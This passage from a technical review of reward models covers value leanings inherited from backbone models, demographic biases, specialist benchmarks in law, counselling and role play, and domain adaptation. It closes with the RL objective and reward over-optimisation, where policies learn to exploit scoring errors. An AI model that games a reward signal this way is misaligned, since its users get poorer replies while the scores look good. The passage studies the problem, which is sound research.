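This ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted it by the token's average probability under the two models:

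$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. If Llama answers "Freedom" half the time and Gemma 5% of the time, the score is 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion has a larger ratio but a score of almost zero.

The researchers compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap generally grew with model size, so choosing a larger starting model from the same family probably won't remove it.

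### Training different backbones on identical data

The ten public reward models also differed in size, developer and training data, so Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They trained each model for two epochs with LoRA and the Bradley–Terry loss, and saved it every 1,000 steps to see how its scores changed.

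In the run on 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved versions. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through the run, and some of the gap remained at the end.

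More data helped, as other runs showed, but not for every backbone:

| Backbones compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | About 100,000 | Much smaller |
| Llama and Qwen | About 100,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, with regularisation | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The Qwen-based model leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with Llama did not appear to narrow during the 77,000-pair run. The last row describes reward models from another team, which kept the backbone's word-producing layer and added a penalty to preserve the backbone's ability to generate text. That penalty may also have preserved the backbone's values, but nobody has tested this by training the same models without it.

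The leanings may be less persistent than they appeared in the controlled runs. The learning rate was 0.00001, about a tenth of a common rate for LoRA, so training may have changed the backbones less than usual. The runs also covered only small models, of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tracked only agency and communion. Other values could take more or less data to change.

### Comparison with specialist datasets

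Most specialist datasets have far fewer than 100,000 pairs. ChiMed-GPT's reward model had 11,400 training pairs and AMIE's had 4,483, while Zhongjing's pairs came from at most 20,000 rankings. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) collected rankings for 2,379 counselling training questions and paired the best and worst replies to each. This gave them about 2,400 pairs per criterion, roughly a fortieth of the amount that brought Llama and Gemma close together.

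Such datasets are probably too small to remove an inherited leaning, but nobody has measured agency and communion in a medical or counselling reward model before and after training. The starting models also differ from those in the comparisons above. Beikzadeh and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, and the early Chinese medical systems used Bloomz or the first LLaMA.

The content of the data could matter as much as the amount. To validate their probability measure, Christian, Thompson and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on just 360 examples that answered questions about the best thing with words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". After 50 epochs, the model gave one of those words in response to every held-out version of the question. Correcting a reward model's values in general would be much harder, because this was a language model trained to imitate answers and tested on questions that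 closely resembled the training ones. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred pairs aimed at a known leaning might do more to correct it than thousands of pairs on other topics.

### What a leaning could change in counselling

Suppose a client says that their mother is ill and wants them to move home, but they have just found a job in another city. A counselling system might write either of these replies:

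- "This job clearly matters to you. What would you choose if the decision were yours alone?"
- "You clearly care about your mother. How could the two of you talk about what you each need?"

Both replies are reasonable, and counsellors might split evenly between them. Suppose a reward model that leans slightly towards agency scores the reply about the job 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a 55% preference, which a normal accuracy test would hardly detect. But if $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of that reply by $e^2$, or 7.4. A system that used to write the two replies equally often would then choose the one about the job 88% of the time. The numbers are invented and training usually stops short of the optimum, but they show how reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a strong one in the system's replies.

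A reward model that inherits a general preference for either autonomy or relationships would suit some clients better than others. Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental health disorder about what they wanted from therapy. On average, they rated empathy, active listening, trust, autonomy and support for self-motivated change almost equally, from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5. Developers therefore have little reason to build in either preference.

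An inherited leaning could also affect how firmly the system keeps to a client's goal. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) studies motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. In one of its preference pairs, a real therapist's reply is directive but keeps to the goal, while a synthetic reply is warmer but abandons it. According to the paper, a reader's choice depends on which quality they value more. A reward model that leaned strongly towards relationships might score the warmer reply higher, even though the dataset marks it as worse.

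A preference for words such as "success" differs from respect for a client's autonomy, which *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) defines as supporting the client's right to decide. Its example of a reply that does this well affirms a communion value by acknowledging the responsibility of "being the backbone of your family". A reply that urges a reluctant client to pursue success could be pushy even if it used many agency words.

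One-word answers may therefore be a poor guide to counselling. Christian, Kirk and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for longer high-scoring answers and saw similar patterns, but they did this with one reward model and didn't formally test the results.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They trained dialogue models from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using two feedback datasets and two training methods. The models had to choose what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

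As in the reward model experiments, the largest changes came early and differences between the backbones persisted. But Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, and generally less on being kind. This is surprising, because the Qwen reward model preferred words about love and friendship. The results don't directly contradict each other, since the studies used different sizes of Qwen and Murthy and colleagues tested dialogue models rather than reward models. But a developer can't assume that a reward model that scores the word "love" highly will also favour gentle replies.

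### Whose opinions reward models reflect

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's rewards into a percentage for each answer, then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

How closely the reward models matched people's opinions overall depended mainly on the model, but the groups they matched better or worse tended to be the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. One weakness of the method is that if a reward model gives every answer nearly the same score, its scores will resemble the opinions of a divided public, even if it has learned nothing about what anyone thinks. Most of the data dates from 2024, and the models are older.

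In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a different leaning in newer models. They tested two trained reward models and four general language models acting as judges, using pairs of replies that expressed opposite values. All six tended to favour secular replies, which give less importance to religion and national pride. They also leaned moderately towards self-expression, which puts quality of life above physical and economic security. Of about 94,000 people in the World Values Survey, 29% combine these two leanings, while 41% hold the opposite pair. The two studies used different models, questions and scoring methods, so they don't establish that reward models in general share any one group's opinions.

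Some biases probably come from preference data instead of the backbone. Christian, Kirk and colleagues compared reward models' rankings of some 7,500 Wikipedia topics with a ranking based on about 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suggest that reward models learn to penalise the names of minority groups because those names often appear in replies rejected for being hateful. The visitors weren't a representative sample, but the difference is very large. In a medical system, a bias like this could lower the score of a reply that correctly mentions a patient's ethnicity as a risk factor.

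A person's identity can also affect the score when it appears only in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a recent Skywork reward model built on Qwen3 8B gave identical replies higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. A difference that is the same for every reply to a prompt wouldn't by itself change what a policy learns. But the paper also found that the model gave higher scores to replies tailored to the version of the prompt it was given, which would teach a policy to answer different groups differently.

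### Correcting a leaning

Describing the intended user in the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work reliably. Elle tried three ways of specifying which group a reward model should represent, and none consistently brought the models closer to that group's opinions. In Ghate and colleagues' tests, when given a user's full profile, the best model chose the matching reply about 75% of the time. Accuracy was above 99% when the profile contained only the relevant facts, so the main difficulty was identifying those facts. When a user's values and preferred style favored different replies, the models usually chose the one that matched the style.

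Beikzadeh and colleagues instead trained a separate reward model for each criterion, including trust and patient autonomy, so that a developer can set the weights explicitly. Each reward model is still built from a starting model, though, which may affect what it scores as trust or autonomy.

Another method changes the reward model's hidden states after training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average hidden state for short answers from the average for long ones, then removed the resulting direction from the hidden state before the final layer calculated the score. This reduced length bias, and similar corrections reduced biases about expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method worked less well on more complex biases, such as favoring answers that agree with the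 user. Fein and colleagues didn't test it on biases about agency and communion, which could be simple or complex.

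## How reward models perform in specialist domains

A clinic or law firm could use an existing reward model trained on general preferences instead of collecting its own ratings. Recent benchmarks for law, counselling and role play measure how well such models judge specialist replies. Some researchers have also trained specialist reward models, and their results give a rough idea of how much domain data helps.

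### New prompts, new writers and new domains

Reward models are usually tested on held-out pairs that have new prompts but the same topics, raters and reply-writing models as the training data. Replies from an unfamiliar model are a harder test, which matters because reinforcement learning keeps changing how the policy writes. A new domain also changes what counts as a good reply, including whether it should ask a question before giving advice.

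A reward model's accuracy on new prompts may not carry over to new domains. *GRAM* trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 400,000 general pairs, once with the Bradley–Terry loss and once as a generative reward model that reads both replies and outputs a letter for the better one. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the Bradley–Terry version scored 69.3% and the generative version 66.8%, a gap small enough to be chance. On RewardBench, which has different kinds of task, the generative version led 80.0% to 74.1%. A developer who compared them only on the held-out pairs would probably have chosen the Bradley–Terry version, which generalised worse.

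The clearest test of how reward models handle replies from unfamiliar sources comes from spoken dialogue. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score recordings of people above synthetic speech with the same words. All the synthetic speech in these training pairs came from one speech generator. The model was 96.6% accurate with that generator, and 98.3%, 95.3% and 90.9% accurate with three unfamiliar ones. A 3-billion-parameter version was 88.6% accurate with the familiar generator, about 93% with two of the new ones and only 72.7% with the third. Testing the smaller model on only one new generator could therefore have been misleading.

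### General reward models in law, counselling and role play

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 pairs of replies to tasks in Chinese law, from reciting a statute to predicting a prison sentence or drafting an indictment. These are written tasks rather than consultations. About 30 language models wrote the replies, and a program or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them against rubrics from legal annotators. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic label. A blind recheck of 5% of the pairs found about 80% agreement.

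*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps clients examine unhelpful thoughts. It uses 118 cases with six sessions each. For every test item, the reward model receives a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one and the latest turns. The test has 6,948 pairs and 6,945 harder items in which the model must pick the counsellor's reply out of five.

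Three licensed practitioners judged 200 of the counselling pairs and agreed with the labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of them. All three agreed with one another on 84%, and the majority choice matched the label on 96%. Together, these figures imply that all three preferred the reply labelled worse in about eight of the 200 pairs.

Role play, like counselling, has no single correct answer. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models could identify which of two replies better suited a fictional character and the story so far. Three annotators, each with at least a master's degree in language processing, compared the replies. The researchers kept a pair if one reply was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. The reported percentages imply that about 430 pairs remained.

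Three public reward models, each with 8 billion parameters, appear in all three studies. The table gives their pairwise accuracy.

| Reward model | Law (Huang and colleagues) | Counselling (Zhou and colleagues) | Role play (Ding and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 8B | 78.1 | 83.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9 | 73.1 | 64.2 |
| Malik and colleagues' model, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.9 | 86.5 | 65.1 |

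The Llama version of Skywork's model led the Qwen version by an average of 6.5 points in Liu and colleagues' general tests, but trailed it by 6 to 11 points in all three specialist domains. Qwen's stronger Chinese may explain its lead in law and part of its lead in role play, where some of the dialogues are in Chinese. Malik and colleagues' model came last of the three in law but had the highest pairwise accuracy of all 16 models in the counselling study. General benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to which reward model will suit a specialist domain, and results from another specialist domain may not be much better.

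Large language models with a suitable prompt did best in law. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.7%, while the best trained reward models reached about 78%. Huang and colleagues conclude that trained reward models transfer weakly to law, but none of those they tested had more than 8 billion parameters. At equal size, the trained models scored higher. Qwen3 8B scored 75.7% with a prompt and 78.1% after Skywork's general preference training, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.4% to 70.9%. General preference training seems to have helped a little in law, and the leading models are probably ahead mainly because they are larger and more capable.

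The legal study also provides indirect evidence that legal knowledge alone isn't enough to judge legal writing. LegalOne-8B, a language model trained for legal work, scored 83.5% on pairs that tested legal knowledge, against 76.5% for Qwen3 8B. On pairs of legal documents, it scored only 54.8%, against 70.6% for Qwen. LegalOne judged the replies from a prompt, without reward model training, so it might do better as the backbone of a reward model.

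In role play, large models had no such advantage. GPT-4o scored 69.1% and GPT-5 67.6%, slightly below the best public reward model at 70.6%. Newer models may do better. The counselling study is also weak evidence about current prompted models, because the strongest it tested were GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

Zhou and colleagues found that leading models identified a counsellor's obvious misconduct, such as judging the client or not listening, more accurately than harm from the treatment itself, such as a loss of hope. Average pairwise accuracy was 85.8% for misconduct and 79.4% for treatment harm. A reward model with this weakness could keep a counselling system polite but fail to detect that the client was getting worse.

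Accuracy fell when models had to pick the counsellor's reply out of five instead of two, with the top model dropping from 86.5% to 67.0%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that pairwise tests overstate what reward models can do, but most of the drop arises because the counsellor's reply must beat four others instead of one. A model that won each comparison 86.5% of the time, independently, would win all four only 56% of the time.

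### How the benchmarks made their rejected replies

ChiMed-GPT's reward model reached 98% accuracy, probably by recognising who had written each answer. Similar shortcuts may exist in the newer benchmarks.

| Study | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | From a language model, often a leading commercial one | From a language model, often a medium-sized one | Length, or the style of stronger models |
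| Zhou and colleagues | The counsellor's original words | From a language model told to add a subtle flaw | The style of counsellors or textbooks |
| Ding and colleagues | Often a line from a novel or script, rephrased by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Often from DeepSeek-V3.1 | Traces of the rephrasing |
| Lu and colleagues | A recording of people | Synthetic speech with the same words | Background noise, or traces of synthesis |

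In law, the preferred replies were on average a third longer than the rejected ones, and nearly twice as long for tasks such as predicting a criminal sentence. The longer reply may be better because it explains more, but a baseline that always picked it would show how well length alone predicts the preferred reply. Huang and colleagues did check whether judges favoured their own replies. The judges chose their own replies less often than those replies were labelled as preferred, so self-preference doesn't seem to have inflated the scores.

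The counselling benchmark is harder to interpret because authorship and quality always coincide. Some of the "original" counsellors are also simulated, since part of the material comes from a synthetic dataset. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of extreme length, but other differences in style remain. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn the counsellors' style. One trained on general preference data may have the opposite bias, towards the polished style of language models, and might give a counsellor's plain remark a lower score for reasons unrelated to therapy.

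Zhou and colleagues checked their benchmark by having reward models choose among 16 new replies, then measuring how closely the chosen replies matched a counsellor's wording. Rankings on their benchmark correlated with this measure at 0.70, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The significance levels they report correspond to a sample of only nine reward models, so the difference means little. The measure also favours counsellors' style, and the benchmark may too.

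Ding and colleagues tried to remove differences in style by having DeepSeek-V3.1 rephrase the human-written lines. Annotators' disagreement then fell from 14.2% to 2.8%, which suggests that style had sometimes misled them. A reward model might still detect the rephrasing and use it as a shortcut. Most general reward models scored between 47% and 71%, so if this shortcut exists, they weren't using it well. A reward model trained on pairs made in the same way would be more likely to learn it.

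In spoken dialogue, the labels for recorded and synthetic speech are designed to show whether a person or a machine produced it. The 7-billion-parameter model was right on every pair that used conversations from the internet, whose real recordings may still contain some background noise. Overall, it matched the benchmark's labels 96.7% of the time, while people matched them 76.7% of the time on a random sample of 20 pairs. The sample is small, but the model may be detecting something that people don't care about, since it agrees with the labels much more often than they do.

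Lu and colleagues argue against this explanation. A separate fake-speech detector scored 38.6% on one of the new generators, where their reward model scored 95.3%. This shows that the reward model doesn't depend on the same clues as that detector, but it could depend on others. They also made pairs of synthetic speech that differed only in whether the wording was written or conversational in style. The reward model scored 97.2% on these, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.8% without special training.

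### Training on domain pairs alone

To see whether legal data would help, Huang and colleagues made about 39,000 training pairs, 33,000 of them from exam questions. Two language models wrote six replies to each question. GPT-5.2 scored the replies against a reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The researchers then trained Bradley–Terry reward models and generative reward models, using reinforcement learning to reward the generative ones for correct verdicts.

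| Method | Legal pairs used in training | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Prompt with a reference answer | 0 | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| Bradley–Terry | 6,000 | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | 39,000 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Generative | 6,000 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| Generative | 39,000 | 79.0 | 70.8 |

Huang and colleagues describe the gains as limited and inconsistent, but the results depend on the backbone. Bradley–Terry training on 6,000 pairs raised the older Qwen2.5's accuracy by over 7 points, more than giving it a reference answer did. The same method lowered the accuracy of Qwen3, which can reason before it gives a verdict. A Bradley–Terry model outputs a score immediately, so losing the chance to reason may have hurt Qwen3 more than the legal data helped.

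With the same backbone, a model trained on general data also outscored one trained on legal data. Skywork's Qwen3 model, trained on 26 million general pairs, scored 78.1% in law, 5 points more than the Bradley–Terry model trained on 39,000 legal pairs. Legal data may still be useful, because Skywork's advantage could come from having over 600 times as many pairs. The legal pairs may also have been too easy, because the best and worst of six replies often differ obviously, and exam questions cover little of what drafting an indictment requires. Huang and colleagues tested the trained models only on law, so it is unknown whether the training worsened their general judgement.

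They recommend a strong general model with a reference answer instead. References raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. But the rubrics behind the labels were based on those same references, so the judges had some of the information used to produce the labels. Zhou and colleagues tested a less favourable setting, in which prompted judges could consult general material on CBT. This raised pairwise accuracy from 83.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 65.1% to 69.5% for a much weaker Llama model. The smaller gains are probably more realistic for a counselling or medical service, where few conversations have a reference reply.

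### Mixing domain pairs with general ones

The largest success for domain data is RoleRM, a reward model that Ding and colleagues built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scored 88.3% on their role-play benchmark, nearly 18 points above the best public reward model. Trained annotators ranked five replies at a time, choosing the best and worst first, then ordering the rest. About 35,000 conversations gave 205,000 preference pairs after filtering.

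Results depended heavily on which pairs of replies the researchers took from each ranking. Training only on replies ranked next to each other, as ChiMed-GPT's developers had done, did not converge reliably. Such replies are often so similar that their order is mostly noise. Using every pair worked better, as did comparing only the best and worst replies with the others. Results improved again when the researchers removed uncertain labels and had several experts recheck the best and worst replies.

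The final version of RoleRM added 50,000 examples from existing role-play datasets and about 106,000 general preference pairs to its training data. Accuracy rose in all seven areas of the benchmark, but because both kinds of data were added together, the improvement can't be credited to the general pairs. The paper reports no score for RoleRM on a general benchmark, so it is unclear whether the mixture preserved its accuracy outside role-play.

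RoleRM also had an advantage in the comparison with other reward models, because its training data and the benchmark came from separate parts of the same role-play collections. It was tested on new prompts from a familiar domain, which was new to the other models. Its 18-point lead shows that good domain data can make a large difference when the test resembles that data, but not how well RoleRM would score replies from a different generator or in another kind of role play.

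*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that general pairs can help in a specialist domain. Its benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, uses 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question comes with six sets of passages, three of which contain the answer. For the other three, the preferred reply admits that the information is missing. A model can't pass by always favouring such refusals, because they are the rejected replies when the passages contain the answer.

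The researchers trained language models with DPO and used the log-probability of a reply as its reward. Summing log-probabilities over every token penalises long replies. For example, a 20-token reply averaging −1 per token scores −20, while a 100-token reply averaging −0.5 scores −50, despite its higher average log-probability. On the legal benchmark, they therefore divided the sum by the number of tokens. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected replies in the training data, which improved the results considerably.

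Training on general pairs with documents, none of them legal, improved legal accuracy for both models in the comparison. Combining those pairs with length-balanced legal ones worked best, raising accuracy by up to 25.6 points over the untrained model. With only 156 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of several points, but a gain that large is well beyond chance. Training mainly on Victorian law also added 16.2 points on a test of American housing statutes, so the skill of checking an answer against documents seems to carry over between legal systems. However, a language model produced the labels, and no lawyer confirmed which replies were legally sound.

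### General training first, domain training second

A developer can also train on general pairs first and domain pairs afterwards. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested this early on in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as a researcher, a manager, a poet and a talk-show host. For each role, they ranked the answer given in that role above the other three and above an ordinary answer from an existing dataset. They then trained a separate reward model for each role.

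| Backbone | General training | Average accuracy after role training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 77.9 |
| Alpaca 7B | None | 77.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | About 91,000 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness | 83.1 |
| Alpaca 7B | The same pairs | 80.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | Those pairs and two further datasets | 82.2 |

General training added about 5 points for LLaMA, although the general data had nothing to do with the four roles. The model probably learned from it how to compare replies. But these domains are mostly styles, and a reward model could pick the talk-show host's answer by its jokes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about domains that need expert knowledge.

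Alpaca is LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 example replies, so the evidence from Tülu 3 suggests it should have been the better backbone, but it gained less from general training than LLaMA did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Alpaca had overfitted to its examples. Their data may have made this worse, because the questions and ordinary answers came from Alpaca's own training set and those answers were always ranked lower, so the reward model had to reject the replies Alpaca had learned to write. Alpaca also did worse on the general pairs, where this problem didn't arise, so narrow fine-tuning may sometimes harm a backbone, as Zhongjing's developers feared.

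Training on the roles reduced accuracy on the general pairs. Using more varied general data in the first stage limited this loss, at a cost of about 1 point on the roles. Another remedy was to keep training the model to write the preferred reply while it learned to score. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) - \mu \log p(y_w \mid x)$$

where $p(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write the preferred reply, and $\mu$ sets how much this counts. With $\mu = 0.1$ in the second stage, the model kept more of its general accuracy and lost almost nothing on the roles. With $\mu = 1$, it lost noticeably more on the roles.

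### Adapting with little or no labelled domain data

Merging adapts a reward model to a domain without preference data from that domain. A developer combines the weights of a general reward model with those of a language model fine-tuned for the domain, for example by averaging them. *DogeRM* (2024) reports that merging improved reward models' performance on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Both models must have the same architecture, and the experiments covered only models with 7 billion parameters.

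A medical developer could try this with little compute by merging a general reward model with a medical dialogue model from the same family. But mathematics and programming problems have right or wrong answers, so gains there may not carry over to judging a consultation. Merging also changes weights set by general preference training, so the developer should retest the merged model on general preference pairs. *DogeRM* leaves reinforcement learning with a merged reward model to future work.

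Unrated replies are another source of data that is easy to collect. In the first stage of *GRAM*, the model learns to write two different replies to each prompt, without labels showing which is better. This stage helps more when the unrated replies come from the target domain, as the earlier comparison on summaries showed.

The second stage trains on labelled pairs with label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If $d$ is the difference between the model's internal scores for the right and wrong letters, the loss becomes

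$$L = -\log \sigma(d) + \epsilon d$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty on large reward gaps, so it is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 1 - \epsilon$. With the *GRAM* setting of $\epsilon = 0.1$, confidence above 90% increases the loss. Discouraging higher confidence seems sensible for medical preferences, where expert raters often disagree.

Trained with both stages, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.7% for label smoothing alone, so the unrated replies improved its general judgement. It also needed few labels for a new task. After training on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it scored 75.6% on that task, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on all 92,000. It needed fewer labels only for the new task, because it had already learned from a large general preference dataset. A summary is also much easier to judge than a long consultation.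 *GRAM* scores a reply by comparing it with another, so the developer has to supply a reference reply each time.

### Scores that shift between domains

A reward model that covers several domains can rank replies well within each domain but score them on different scales. In Lu and colleagues' speech model, the preferred replies in internet conversations scored around 0.8. In studio recordings of scripted dialogue, the median preferred reply scored about −0.24, even though the model ranked 92.3% of the scripted pairs correctly. Synthetic speech from one unfamiliar generator averaged 0.29. A rule that accepted every score above zero would therefore have rejected more than half of the preferred scripted replies and probably accepted much of that synthetic speech.

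These differences remained even though Lu and colleagues had added a penalty to keep scores near zero:

$$L_{\text{centre}} = \big(r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l)\big)^2$$

A pair of replies scored 0.8 and −0.8 has no penalty, while a pair scored 5.8 and 4.2 has a penalty of 100, although the gap is 1.6 in both cases. The penalty lowered the average score of preferred replies from 5.03 to 0.32 and raised accuracy from 95.4% to 96.7%. But it was only one part of the loss, and it didn't bring every kind of recording to the same level.

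A medical developer who needs a cut-off could set one for each department, using replies that its own specialists have already judged.

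## Training the dialogue system against the reward model

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of replies, but during reinforcement learning the replies change as the policy learns to write more of whatever scores well. If the reward model overrates some kind of reply, the policy will probably learn to produce it.

### The objective and its solution

For one dialogue context $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward after the KL penalty:

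$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

The best possible policy, given earlier without its constant, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$ over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, rearrange the formula to give the reward:

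$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ terms and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

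A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model, while a small one moves nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring replies. (Some papers use $\beta$ for the inverse and write $e^{\beta r}$, so a large $\beta$ means strong optimisation.) Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value such as the 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues used for HuatuoGPT means little without the scale of the rewards.

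In practice, training only approaches this solution. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and some train only part of the network. Reinforcement learning changed only the last two layers of HuatuoGPT, for example.

### How a small scoring error grows

Suppose a patient has had a cough for three weeks. Reply A asks whether they have lost weight or coughed up blood. Reply B says that most coughs clear up on their own and suggests honey. The fine-tuned model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. Physicians slightly prefer A, so an accurate reward model would score it 0.2 higher. The actual reward model is off by 0.3 in B's favor, so it scores B 0.1 higher. The table shows how often the best policy would write B.

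| $\beta$ | With accurate scores | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 0.001% | 97% |

The error multiplies the odds of B by $e^{0.3/\beta}$, which is 1.35 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 400 when $\beta$ is 0.05. It therefore hardly matters under weak optimisation (large $\beta$), but under strong optimisation (small $\beta$) the system almost stops asking the question. In a test of pairwise accuracy, this error would count as one wrong pair, as would an error ten times as large.

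A real policy chooses among far more than two replies. As the number of replies grows, the reward model is more likely to greatly overrate a poor one, and the exponential gives such replies the largest boost.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect systematically. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called it the gold model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 90,000 pairs of replies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

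They described the gold score with two formulas, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects the early benefit of optimisation, and $b$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that benefit. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, so the decline is more gradual.

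Best-of-N sampling changes a policy surprisingly little. The KL divergence from the original policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 replies, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula from data up to 1,000 replies, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000.

Random noise in the scores can explain part of the gap between proxy and gold. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then the share of any rise in the score that reflects better quality is

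$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When true quality and the reward model's random error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. Such noise slows the improvement but, as Gao and colleagues point out, can't make quality fall, so a fall must have another cause. A likely one is a feature, such as detail or reassurance, that helps in ordinary replies but does harm in extreme amounts.

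Larger proxy reward models and more data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't. AMIE's 4,483 pairs are not far above that threshold of 2,000, though modern backbones may need fewer comparisons than the GPT-3 models in this study.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, runs with a KL penalty had no better gold scores than runs without one at the same distance from the starting policy. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

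### What later studies added

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

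Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the average gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

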